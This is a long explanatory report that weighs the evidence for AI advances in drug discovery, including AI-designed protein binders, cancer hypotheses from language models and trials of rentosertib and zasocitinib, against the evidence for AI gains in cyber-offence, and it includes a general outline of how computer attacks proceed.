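# Evidence for AI breakthroughs in medicine and science compared with evidence for AI gains in cyber-offence

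## The two kinds of claim and what would prove them

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, promise that AI will help cure cancer and other diseases. They also warn that AI is becoming good at attacking computer systems. Both claims concern the same models, but the evidence for them differs in kind and amount. As of early December 2026, no drug widely accepted as AI-discovered had approval in the United States, while two models had solved the hardest simulated computer network at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. Whether that comparison is fair depends on what would count as proof in each field, which in turn depends on how people make medicines and break into computers.

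### From target to approved drug

Most new medicines start from a target, a protein or other molecule in the body that researchers believe plays a part in a disease. Chemists screen large collections of compounds for the few that act on the target, then adjust their structure until one looks potent and selective enough to develop. Researchers test that compound in animals to estimate which doses are toxic and whether it helps against an imitation of the disease. If it passes, it becomes a candidate drug, and its developer asks a regulator (in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, or FDA) for permission to test it in people.

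The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, describes three phases of testing in people. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can learn what dose the body tolerates. Cancer drugs go to cancer patients from the start. In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients and look for side effects and first signs of benefit, but the FDA warns that trials of this size are too small to show whether a drug helps. To find that out, Phase 3 trials enrol 300 to 3,000 patients and typically compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. They measure an endpoint, an outcome such as survival or lung capacity that the researchers chose in advance. A developer needs adequate data from two large controlled trials before applying for approval.

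Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, estimated how long each stage lasts and how many candidates survive it:

| Stage | Average length (months) | Average people per trial | Share that moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | 31.2 | – | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 27.8 | 51 | 60.2% |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 | 235 | 35.9% |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 | 630 | 65.5% |
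| FDA review | 16.2 | – | 88.3% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives 8.5%, the share of candidates that get from the laboratory stage to the market. For cancer drugs the share is 4.1%, the lowest of any disease area in the report. A candidate that has already reached Phase 1 has about a one in eight chance of reaching the market.

The stage lengths add up to a little over twelve years, but developers often begin one phase before the previous one has finished, which brings the total to just under ten. Newer industry figures are higher. IQVIA, which runs trials and sells data about them, reports in *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) that the clinical part alone took a median of ten years in 2025. Its research arm, the IQVIA Institute, found in *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) that the idle gaps between trials had grown by three months.

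Sources disagree about success rates in individual phases. The FDA guide has only 25 to 30% of drugs getting past Phase 3, less than half the share in the table. Sources agree more closely on the overall failure rate. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) collected 60 published estimates covering 1963 to 2017 and found that about 91% of the candidates entering human trials in the 2010s failed. The rate was about 90% in the 1960s and dipped to 80% in the 1980s. Several of these researchers belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that the present system works badly, but other researchers arrive at nearly the same number.

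*Why 90% of clinical drug development fails and how to improve it?* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2022) attributes 40 to 50% of failures to lack of efficacy, meaning the drug did not help patients enough, often because they could not tolerate a dose high enough to work. Toxicity accounts for another 30%, poor "drug-like properties" (for example, the drug dissolves badly or the liver clears it too fast) for 10 to 15%, and commercial or planning decisions for about 10%. In the 1990s, poor drug-like properties caused 30 to 40% of failures. Chemists have largely fixed that problem, but a better-made molecule still fails if it acts on the wrong target, and the overall success rate has hardly changed.

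### What counts as a cure

The US National Cancer Institute's patient guide, *Understanding Cancer Prognosis*, defines a cure as treatment that leaves no trace of the cancer, which never comes back. Remission means only that signs and symptoms have lessened. Even in complete remission, when all of them have disappeared, some cancer cells can remain in the body for years. Some doctors say a patient is "cured" after five years of complete remission, because most cancers that return do so within that time, but strictly they can say only that there are no signs of cancer now. A trial that has run for two years therefore cannot demonstrate a cure in this sense.

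Trials therefore measure other outcomes, such as overall survival and disease-free survival. Overall survival is the share of patients still alive after a given time, and disease-free survival is the share who show no signs of cancer over a given time after treatment. A drug can improve either one without curing anybody. For example, a drug that gives patients with an incurable tumour an extra year has a real benefit but doesn't cure them.

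Statistics on earlier detection mislead more easily, because survival is usually measured from diagnosis. If a patient will die of a tumour in 2032 whatever doctors do, and a scan finds it in 2028, she survives four years. If a better scan finds it in 2026, she survives six and counts as a five-year survivor, even though she lives no longer. Finding a cancer early saves a life only when earlier treatment changes the outcome, and researchers have to show that separately.

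"Cancer" also covers many diseases. The National Cancer Institute counts more than 100 types, according to DeepTech's *AI治病，走到哪一步了？* (2026), a Chinese article on how far medical AI has come. Tumours of different organs grow from different cells, and different genes drive their growth. Two patients with the same diagnosis may have few mutations in common. Even a single tumour contains several populations of cells, so a drug may kill the sensitive ones and leave a resistant minority to grow back. A successful trial therefore establishes a benefit for the kind of patient it enrolled, such as people with high-risk melanoma whose tumours surgeons have already removed, and no technology is likely to deliver a single "cure for cancer". DeepTech reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has called talk of AI curing cancer a cliché.

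### What "AI-discovered" means

Nobody has agreed on how much AI must contribute before a drug counts as an "AI drug", so the label can apply whether AI contributed a great deal or almost nothing. Assessing the claim therefore requires knowing what the software did.

The more ambitious programmes use AI to pick the drug's target. The usual example is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a candidate for a lung-scarring disease. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, AI both identified its target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule that blocks it. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, looked at AI-enabled programmes in small drug companies and found that the largest group used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew. Fewer used it to find the target, and only a handful did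 both, as with rentosertib. The choice of target matters because the biggest cause of failure is lack of efficacy. Software that designs molecules can make them more potent or easier for the body to absorb, but a well-designed molecule can still fail if the idea about the disease is wrong.

AI can also rank options that other methods have produced. Moderna and Merck tailor a melanoma vaccine to each patient, and an algorithm helps choose up to 34 of the tumour's mutations for the vaccine to teach the immune system to recognise. In August 2026 the companies announced that the vaccine, given with an existing cancer drug, had succeeded in a Phase 3 trial. As DeepTech points out, no group in the trial received a vaccine with mutations chosen by another method. The trial is good evidence for the treatment, but it doesn't show how much the algorithm added.

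Support work is further down still, and includes predicting how the body will absorb a drug, finding patients for a trial, and preparing documents for the regulator. The FDA has received more than 500 drug submissions with some AI component since 2016, but this does not mean that AI invented 500 drugs.

Whether zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, counts as an AI-discovered drug depends on the definition. Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025) described it as developed with AI. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that follows the field, traces it instead to physics-based modelling, begun around 2016, that calculates how tightly each variant of a molecule should bind to a target, which others had already validated. Nimbus Therapeutics, the small company that discovered the drug, did combine this modelling with machine learning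 to assess more than 13,000 compounds. But its head of research, whom AIAIAI.FYI quotes from the trade publication PharmaVoice, said "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". The FDA expects to decide on zasocitinib in early 2027. If it approves the pill, sources will differ on whether the US market has one AI-discovered drug or none.

### How an attack on a computer system proceeds

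An attacker first looks for a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in how it is set up that could let an outsider in. A server that still has its factory password is vulnerable even if its code is perfect. The attacker then needs an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses the flaw to do something, such as read files or run commands on the machine. Many flaws never lead to an exploit because they are too awkward to use.

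A successful exploit gives the attacker access, often to a machine of little value, such as a computer at a hospital's reception desk. The attacker collects passwords and permissions there and uses them to spread through the network until they reach something valuable, perhaps the patient database. Only then can they pursue their goal, which may be to steal the records or to lock them and demand a ransom. Someone who can find flaws in code but cannot move beyond the first machine has not carried out this attack. The meaning of an AI hacking test therefore depends on whether it covers one step or the whole chain.

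A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Even an organisation that installs every update promptly is exposed to zero-days. Many attackers never need one, though, because some customers are slow to install published fixes and can still be attacked through the old flaws.

Testing a full attack on someone else's network without permission is a crime, so evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with their own machines, user accounts and deliberate weaknesses. A person or a model can attempt every step of an attack there, from first access to final goal, without harming anyone.

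### A ladder of evidence

A protein that binds to its target in a test tube and a model that gets through a simulated network are hard to compare directly, so it helps to place both on a four-level scale: success on a benchmark, success in a realistic test, success in the real world, and a measurable effect on a population.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a marking scheme. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes examples from both fields. On a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. Models overtook them in 2024 and later beat that score by up to 60%. Models also completed half of the cyber tasks that the institute rates as apprentice level, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Benchmark results are available early and are inexpensive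 to produce, but they make models look somewhat more capable than they are, because somebody has already chosen the problem and knows what a good answer looks like.

For the second rung, the model's work has to succeed in a test that stands in for real use. In medicine, this is a laboratory experiment on proteins, cells or animals. DeepTech describes one in which Anthropic's model Claude designed 1,320 small proteins, and an outside laboratory made them and found that 354 attached to their intended targets. Anthropic itself said that these were not drugs. The equivalent for hacking is a cyber range, and the two models that solved the UK institute's hardest one belong on this rung. Success in these tests may not carry over to real use, because animals respond to many drugs differently from people, and a real company may have staff watching for intruders.

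A medicine reaches the third rung, success in the world, when patients do better in a controlled trial. A Phase 2 trial can suggest that they do, but convincing evidence comes from Phase 3. In zasocitinib's two Phase 3 trials, 69 to 71% of patients on the pill had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13% on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The pill is therefore on the third rung, regardless of how much credit AI deserves. For cyber-offence, the third rung is either a break-in at a real organisation in which a model did a substantial part of the work, or a zero-day that a model found in software people use and that the maker confirmed.

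At this level, it takes less evidence to prove a claim about cyberattacks than one about medicine. A single documented break-in is enough to show that a model can help carry one out. One recovered patient proves very little about a drug, since roughly one in eight of the psoriasis patients on placebo also recovered, and only a comparison across hundreds of people can separate the drug's effect from chance. However, drug developers have strong reasons to announce a success, while attackers try to hide theirs and victims often keep quiet. A shortage of public cases is therefore weaker evidence that AI-assisted attacks are rare than that AI-derived cures are.

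Evidence on the top rung is measured in lives or losses. In medicine, this would be a national fall in deaths from some disease that researchers could trace to AI-discovered drugs or AI-assisted screening. It would arrive late even if everything went well, because a new treatment has to reach many patients and then, as the National Cancer Institute notes, its benefit takes years to see. In cyber-offence, it would be a rise in total cybercrime losses, beyond the existing trend, that investigators could attribute to AI. AI's effect on losses is hard to isolate because defenders use the same models to find and repair flaws. A flat total could mean that AI has changed little, or that it has strengthened attack and defence about equally.

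## Laboratory experiments on cancer biology and drug design

Most of the medical results that AI companies cite come from laboratory experiments, the second rung of that ladder. These experiments involve no patients, but they give the earliest physical evidence of whether a model's proposal was right.

### From predicting proteins to designing them

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein can attach to. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence in minutes and, according to DeepTech, has predicted about 200 million structures. Shaywitz (2026) explains in *AI in Drug R&D* that the problem suited AI unusually well because decades of experiments had supplied correct answers to learn from, and because folding works so similarly across species that a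 model can pool data from very distantly related ones.

AlphaFold usually gives one shape per protein, but real proteins change shape with temperature, with the surrounding solution, and when another molecule attaches. Researchers who compared predictions with measured structures found errors even where AlphaFold's confidence score was high, such as in the angle between two parts of a protein or in the position of its side chains, the small groups that a drug often touches. A drug designer can use the prediction to decide where to look but still has to check by experiment how the drug and protein touch.

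Newer models predict the structure of a protein and its attached molecule together, a method called co-folding. In a personal blog post, *AI can now design drugs in seconds*, Dubach writes that the model from Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, can predict how a protein changes shape around a drug and can find hidden pockets in proteins, including one that took experimenters 15 years to find. Dubach thinks it plausible but unproven that better structure predictions will lead to drugs that work better in patients.

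Other models start from a target and design a protein, called a binder, to attach to it. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that the earliest projects of this kind had to screen 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a few that worked, whereas recent methods need tens to hundreds. *Latent-X* (2025) describes a model that needed 30 to 100 designs per target and found strong binders against every target in its tests. Manifold Bio, working with the chipmaker NVIDIA, tested a million designs against 127 targets at once and reported specific binders for 68% of the targets. This percentage does not show how many of the million designs worked.

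In June 2026 Biohub, a non-profit founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, released the model ESMFold2. According to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026), laboratory tests confirmed that its designs bound tightly to five targets in cancer and immunology, and the release included 1.1 billion predicted structures. Biohub says that a binder normally takes three to four years to become a preclinical candidate and that ESMFold2 can, within days, produce designs for testing. These times are not directly comparable, because a design ready for its first test still needs much more work to become a preclinical candidate.

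How well such models generalize beyond their training examples is disputed. *The Generalization Wall* (2026), a blog post by Saram Consulting, argues from four benchmarks that models for molecular design mostly interpolate between known cases. If so, they would help most with targets that biologists already understand well.

### Claude's protein binders

These models are specialist programs, and an expert may need days or weeks to get good designs from them. Anthropic's August 2026 protein experiment tested whether two versions of Claude, a general-purpose model, could do the expert's work. The versions were Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview.

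Anthropic's researchers chose 16 targets and wrote instructions of about 16,000 words. About a third of the text was scientific advice, such as which programs to use and how to judge a design. The rest covered things like budgeting computer time and checking results. The instructions did not specify where on a target a protein should attach, or suggest a design. During a run, staff only approved access requests and restarted crashed sessions. At the end, they ordered the proteins.

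Claude did everything in between. It read up on each target, picked a patch of its surface, and installed and ran open-source design programs. Some of these generate a backbone, the path the protein chain should follow, and others choose amino acids likely to fold into that path. Co-folding models then estimate whether the protein would attach to the target. Claude threw out weak designs, reworked promising ones and returned a ranked list of 30 for each target. In one format, each model had 48 hours and $50,000 of computing to work on 14 targets at once. In the other, it had 24 hours and $10,000 of computing for a single target.

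The laboratory tested 1,440 designs. One target, a form of the muscle-regulating protein GDF-8, clumped together during testing and gave no usable measurements. Excluding the 120 designs for that target left 1,320 designs against 15 targets.

Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss laboratory company, received all of the designs. It fixed each protein to a sensor and washed the target over it at five concentrations. If the protein binds, the sensor's signal rises with the target's concentration. Twist Bioscience, an American company, received 1,260 of the designs and tested them with a different set-up. Neither company knew which model had produced a design or how Claude had ranked it, and their results agreed for 89% of the designs that both measured. Anthropic combined the two sets of results under a rule written after both had arrived. This could have biased the total in Claude's favour, but Adaptyv's results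 alone give nearly the same total, 336 binders instead of 354.

| Run | Designs | Binders | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |
| Opus 4.8, one target at a time (two targets only) | 90 | 4 | 4.4% |
| Total | 1,320 | 354 | 26.8% |

Fourteen of the 15 targets had at least one design that attached. Many of the designs were variants of one another, but the share that attached is nearly the same when counting only the best-ranked variant of each backbone, at 24.7% (200 of 809).

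Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports a hit rate of 22 to 35%, depending on the set-up, compared with the 10 to 15% typical of such projects. That range leaves out the two Opus 4.8 runs in the fourth row, though those covered hard targets. The comparison is also loose because hit rates varied far more between targets than between runs. For example, 72 of 90 designs attached to TREM2, a receptor on immune cells, while none of 90 attached to maltose-binding protein, which comes from a bacterium.

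A better comparison is available for six of the targets, because Adaptyv had earlier held open design competitions on them and measured the entries in the same laboratory. Adaptyv concludes that Claude beat the hit rate of every competition, but Shanehsazzadeh found a statistically clear lead in only four. For example, 10 of Claude's 90 designs attached to EGFR, a receptor involved in tumour growth, compared with 20 of 284 competition entries, a difference that could be due to chance. Claude also had an advantage over the contestants, since its reading list covered the results of four of the competitions. No human team attempted the same task with the same tools and budget, so the experiment shows that Claude can do an expert's job but not whether it does that job better than an expert.

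Claude's clearest win was on RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins. Of Claude's 90 designs, 28 bound to RBX1, compared with 9 of the competition's 245. Laboratories report binding strength as a concentration, and a lower figure means tighter binding. Claude's top-ranked design measured 3.9 nanomolar, compared with 45 nanomolar for the competition's winning protein, which was remade and tested alongside it.

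The result on TNFα is more surprising. This protein drives inflammation, and medicines such as Humira work by blocking it. Several groups had tried to design binders for it by computer and reported no success. Twelve of Claude's 150 designs bound to it. All twelve came from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic regards as the less capable model overall, and they derive from only four backbones. Anthropic doesn't know why Mythos Preview failed, but luck may be part of the reason, since each run was done only once.

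The failures bear on the dispute about interpolation. BBF-14 is an artificial protein with no relatives in nature, and only 3 of 90 designs attached to it, all weakly. This would fit models that rely on familiar examples, but Claude did even worse on maltose-binding protein, which is natural and well studied. The designs were not copies, since 98% had no close match among proteins with measured structures. However, most of the 15 targets already had a large literature, so the experiment provides little evidence about targets that biologists barely know.

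### Why a binder is not a drug

Tests showed that the 354 binders stick to their targets, but nobody checked whether any of them changed what its target does. A protein can attach to the wrong side of a growth receptor on a cancer cell and leave the receptor working normally. Claude reduced that risk by aiming mostly at the surfaces where a target's natural partners bind, because a protein attached there is more likely to interfere with them. But nobody has measured the structure of any of the designs, so all the pictures of them attached to their targets are predictions.

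Adaptyv says developers would next need to put the protein into a form that industry can manufacture and that stays stable in storage, and then show that binding has the intended effect in living cells. They would then need to test it in miniature organs grown from human cells, then in animals and patients. Each step is harder than the one before. The protein also has to reach the right tissue without attaching to other things, and the immune system may clear it before it gets there.

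A binder for a human protein may not attach to the mouse version, so an ordinary mouse experiment cannot test it. Claude had instructions to aim for binders that work across species, and 130 of the 233 tested against the mouse version of their target attached to it. For PD-L1, a protein that many tumours use to hold off immune cells, only 2 of 36 did, both weakly.

Most molecules known to act on a biological target have not become drugs. Shaywitz notes that public databases hold more than a million such molecules, while the number of drugs on the market is in the thousands. AI can add many molecules to these databases without producing any new drugs.

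### Cancer hypotheses from language models

Researchers have also used language models to suggest how existing compounds might work against cancer. The best-known of these models is C2S-Scale, which Google and Yale University presented in October 2025.

Its subject was how tumours hide from the immune system. Cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, held in molecules called MHC-I, and killer T cells inspect these fragments for signs of cancer. Dana-Farber, a cancer institute in Boston, describes an analysis of more than 5,000 tumour samples in which, across many cancers, few or none of the expected fragments appeared on the surface. Without these fragments, T cells cannot recognise the cancer cells and so do not attack them. Doctors call tumours that escape notice "cold", and treatments that rely on the immune system often fail against them.

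Rizvi, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis*, turned measurements of gene activity in individual cells into text, with one "sentence" per cell. They trained models on more than a billion tokens (pieces of text) from these sentences and from biological writing. The largest model had 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

The researchers then used the model to run a virtual drug screen, according to Weights & Biases' *Google DeepMind's Gemma-Based Model Uncovers a New Cancer Therapy Pathway*. The model predicted the effects of thousands of compounds with a low level of immune signalling and with none. The researchers wanted a compound that would increase the display of fragments (antigen presentation) only when the low-level signalling was present, because such a drug would amplify an immune response that had already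 begun. One of the model's top candidates was silmitasertib, an existing compound that blocks an enzyme called CK2. Google found no earlier report that silmitasertib increases antigen presentation, according to Tomorrow's World Today. The researchers said their smaller models had missed the effect, Digital Health Insights reports.

Scientists at Yale tested the prediction on human neuroendocrine cells, a type missing from the model's training data. The announcement, which AI Singapore's *Google’s Gemma AI model helps discover new potential cancer therapy pathway* (2025) reproduces, gives the outcome of each treatment:

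| Treatment of the cells | Effect on antigen presentation |
|---|---|
| Silmitasertib alone | None |
| Low-dose interferon (an immune signal) alone | Modest increase |
| Both together | Increase of roughly 50% |

The two single treatments were controls, needed to tell whether the drug had amplified the immune signal or one ingredient alone had produced the whole effect. Google says that repeated laboratory tests confirmed the prediction, and *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B* reports that the effect appeared in two human cell models.

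This is evidence that the model found something new, but one confirmed prediction doesn't show how often its predictions are right. The Claude experiment is more informative about that rate because it includes every failure. The 50% figure describes what cells display, and T cells might not kill noticeably more tumour cells as a result.

*Beyond platinum sensitivity*, a review of research on small-cell lung cancer (itself a neuroendocrine tumour), describes several ways besides silmitasertib to make tumours more visible to the immune system. In experimental systems, for instance, blocking the enzyme LSD1 increased antigen presentation and also improved killing by T cells, which is closer to what a patient needs. According to the review, however, researchers have yet to establish whether any of these mechanisms can be used in the clinic.

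Google's Co-Scientist covers more of the research process. According to Nature Asia, some of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, propose hypotheses and experiments, while others interpret the results and refine the ideas. Its developers asked it for treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, and it proposed new drug candidates and combinations. Several of the ideas involved repurposing drugs developed for other diseases, which can save time because safety data often exist already. In laboratory cultures, some of the proposed drugs inhibited leukaemia cells at concentrations that doctors could realistically use. This matters because many substances kill cancer cells in a dish at doses that no patient could survive.

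The Co-Scientist paper appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, together with a paper on Robin, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse (Clinical Laboratory International, 2026). Robin's main result was a repurposed drug candidate for an eye disease, also tested in cells. Co-Scientist ran on Gemini 2.0, a Google model from late 2024, so the published evidence lags well behind what current models can do. Outside cancer, Drug Target Review (2026) reports several papers from early 2026 in which AI-designed molecules worked in laboratory tests, including a short protein fragment that kills staphylococcus bacteria.

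### Many technical results, little clinical effect

In August 2026 *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* published a commentary, led by Andreas Bender, on the overall impact of such results. Shaywitz, a co-author, says it concludes that AI is used throughout the drug industry but its effects don't appear in the productivity statistics, and that evidence of clinically relevant impact is "disappointingly limited".

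The commentary's main reason is that AI has been applied where data are plentiful. The commentary modelled the effect of making each stage of drug development faster, cheaper or more successful by the same amount. Improving success in patients mattered most, especially around Phase 2, where nearly two thirds of candidates drop out. Most AI work goes into a much earlier step, finding molecules that act on a target, because laboratories have plenty of labelled examples for it.

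The paper also questions the data. A measurement from one cell type at one dose may reveal little about a patient, and the same experiment can produce a different result in another laboratory. Pooling such data makes a dataset larger but not necessarily more informative. Project teams also need to know whether a model improves a decision, such as which compound to advance, and standard scores don't measure that. Two models can have the same average score even if one is good at spotting the few compounds worth pursuing and the other at rejecting dangerous ones.

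Shaywitz also cites Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro and thinks the industry has become good at making molecules but still doesn't know enough about which targets cause disease. In 2024, 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings, and each had more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of drugs in development had nearly doubled in a decade, while the number of new targets entering development each year had fallen sharply. Koller's company works on disease biology, so the argument suits her business, but this crowding would be hard to explain if a lack of molecules were the main obstacle.

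Defenders of the laboratory results can reply that saving time at the bench is valuable even if later stages get no faster. At the typical hit rate of 10 to 15%, finding 354 binders would have taken 2,360 to 3,540 designs instead of 1,320, assuming equally difficult targets. Testing only the designs Claude ranked highest could save more. In the three large runs, 49% of its first choices bound to their targets, against 28% of all designs, and a laboratory that had made only the top five for each target would still have found a binder for 13 of the 14 targets that yielded any. Adaptyv estimates that a project of this kind, including a second round of improvements, once took a whole laboratory a year and now takes a few weeks and a couple of thousand dollars. Adaptyv has a commercial interest because it sells the tests, and Anthropic budgeted more than that for computing alone, roughly $3,600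 to $10,000 per target. But even ten times Adaptyv's estimate would be much less than the cost of a year of a laboratory's work.

AI can also shorten routine analysis, although the gain here is easier to overstate. In a second test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one chemical sample. Working on both files in parallel, Claude took 23 minutes to analyse the compound's structure and 19 to measure its purity, which it put at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement. But according to its records, each spectrum used for the structural analysis took only about two minutes of hands-on processing, so much of the time Claude saved on that analysis was waiting time.

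Savings in laboratory work do not make a drug candidate more likely to work in patients. In *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, Pearlman (2026) compares Phase 2 trials to a slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, where a fast car gets through no sooner than a slow one. He cites the venture investor Bruce Booth, who supports using AI in biology but expects an abundance of new candidates to worsen the industry's productivity problem for a time.

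DeepTech proposes easing the bottleneck by using AI to reject bad candidates before they reach it. The Claude experiment shows how far this approach has come for binding, the simplest property. The co-folding scores separated good designs from bad ones better than chance within a single target, but were much less reliable between targets. The typical score was about 0.7 for maltose-binding protein designs and almost the same for designs targeting VEGF-A, a growth factor for blood vessels, but laboratory tests showed that every design for the first failed, while 54 of 90 for the second succeeded.

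## Trials in patients of medicines made with AI

The most complete results in patients come from three medicines: Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, Takeda's zasocitinib, and the melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck. Software did a different job in each, so success in each would support a different conclusion about AI.

### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease of unknown cause in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. The FDA approved two drugs for it in 2014, nintedanib and pirfenidone, but they only slow the damage, so a drug that improved lung function would be an advance. Fierce Biotech's *Taking on pharma giants, Endeavor links IPF drug to improved lung function* reports that in trials of the two drugs, lung function still got worse over a year in 70% of patients on nintedanib and 77% of those on pirfenidone.

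Insilico used a program called PandaOmics to look for a target. According to the review *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story*, the company trained its models on biological measurements from patients with lung fibrosis, and on text such as scientific papers and trial results. Its researchers limited the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) and receptors, and favoured targets that a small molecule could block and that were new enough to patent. They chose the kinase TNIK from the resulting short list. People therefore shaped the result by deciding what kind of target the software should look for.

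A second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit TNIK. The review *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that the molecules had to form hydrogen bonds with a particular spot on the enzyme, and a water-repelling part was added to fill a deep pocket nearby. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting compound reduced scarring in several organs in animals and that 78 healthy volunteers tolerated it in a Phase 1 trial.

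Chemists had already made inhibitors of the enzyme TNIK as possible cancer drugs, although Insilico Medicine (2026) calls it a "novel AI-identified target". The main novelty was the proposal that blocking TNIK would treat scarred lungs.

The first test of that proposal in patients was a Phase 2a trial, which is a small, early Phase 2 trial. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, randomly assigned 71 patients to placebo (17 people) or to the drug at 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day (18 people each). Neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. The trial ran for 12 weeks at 22 sites in China, and patients could stay on their usual medication.

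Its primary endpoint was safety. At least one adverse event occurred in 12 of the 17 patients on placebo, in 13 of 18 on the lowest dose, and in 15 of 18 on each of the other two schedules. Serious side effects linked to treatment were uncommon and about equally frequent in all groups. The most common reasons for stopping treatment early were liver toxicity and diarrhoea, according to the paper as quoted in the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development. Liver problems matter because patients may take the drug for years, and a 12-week trial with 54 treated patients can reveal only common harms.

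The result that made the news was a secondary one, the change in forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group taking 60 mg once a day and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The 95% confidence intervals, which indicate the uncertainty in each average due to chance, run from 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the drug and from −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo.

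These intervals are wide and overlap. The two averages differ by about 119 mL, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a 95% range of about −11 to 249 mL for the difference, so the true effect could be large or zero. The 60 mg group also had the best result of three, and the best result among several small groups tends to overstate the true effect. Two findings support a real effect. BiopharmaTrend reports that the benefit increased with the dose, which chance alone would be less likely to produce. Another review, *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, notes that blood levels of several proteins connected with scarring, including one that forms part of collagen, fell in treated patients.

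Similar early results from other lung-fibrosis drugs help in judging how much weight to give this result. Endeavor BioMedicines has linked its candidate, which nobody presents as an AI discovery, to better lung function in a Phase 2a trial. Another candidate, bexotegrast, slowed the loss of lung capacity over 12 weeks and reduced signs of collagen in the lungs, but its developer, Pliant Therapeutics, later abandoned a larger trial in 2025 over safety concerns.

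Insilico began a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in July 2026. The trial will compare the drug with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, and the main results are expected in October 2029. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company decided to skip Phase 2b in China. Developers normally use that step to confirm the benefit and settle the dose in a few hundred people. Skipping it saves time, but it means the Phase 3 trial will be the first one large enough to show whether the drug works. Even if the trial succeeds, rentosertib may not replace the older drugs quickly, because they are about to lose patent protection and become cheaper, according to an expert interviewed by Drug Discovery News.

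If Phase 3 succeeds, AI will deserve more credit than for either of the other two medicines, because it supplied much of the idea about the disease as well as the molecule. The review *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* already treats the drug's progress as confirmation that AI can help pick targets and improve molecules. That is fair for molecules, since people can take the compound and it reaches the body in useful amounts, but premature for the target, because a trial of 71 people that cannot exclude zero benefit doesn't confirm that blocking TNIK helps. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*, written when the Phase 2a results came out, was more careful, acknowledging that no drug discovered with AI had yet made it through clinical testing.

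### Zasocitinib for psoriasis

Zasocitinib has much stronger trial results, but AI contributed less to them. The pill blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on immune signals involved in psoriasis. Bristol Myers Squibb was already selling a TYK2 blocker, Sotyktu (deucravacitinib), when zasocitinib entered Phase 3, so doctors knew that blocking the enzyme helps. Nimbus, which discovered zasocitinib, needed a better molecule to block the enzyme, and ran its physics-based simulations on Schrödinger's software. Fierce Biotech reports that Takeda bought the drug in 2022 for $4 billion upfront.

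Two Phase 3 trials compared zasocitinib with placebo and with apremilast, an older psoriasis pill. AJMC (2026), a medical journal's news service, gives the results after 16 weeks. The ranges cover both trials:

| Outcome at week 16 | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | about 70% | 30–32% | 11–13% |
| At least 90% improvement in severity score | 52–61% | 16–17% | 4–5% |
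| Completely clear skin | 25–33% | under 5% | under 1% |

The benefit over placebo was visible by week 4. Through week 24, the most common side effects were respiratory infections, colds and acne, according to AJMC (2025).

A third trial tested zasocitinib against Sotyktu. Dermatology Times reports that researchers randomly assigned 606 people to take one pill or the other for 16 weeks. At the end, more than 35% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with about 14% of those on Sotyktu.

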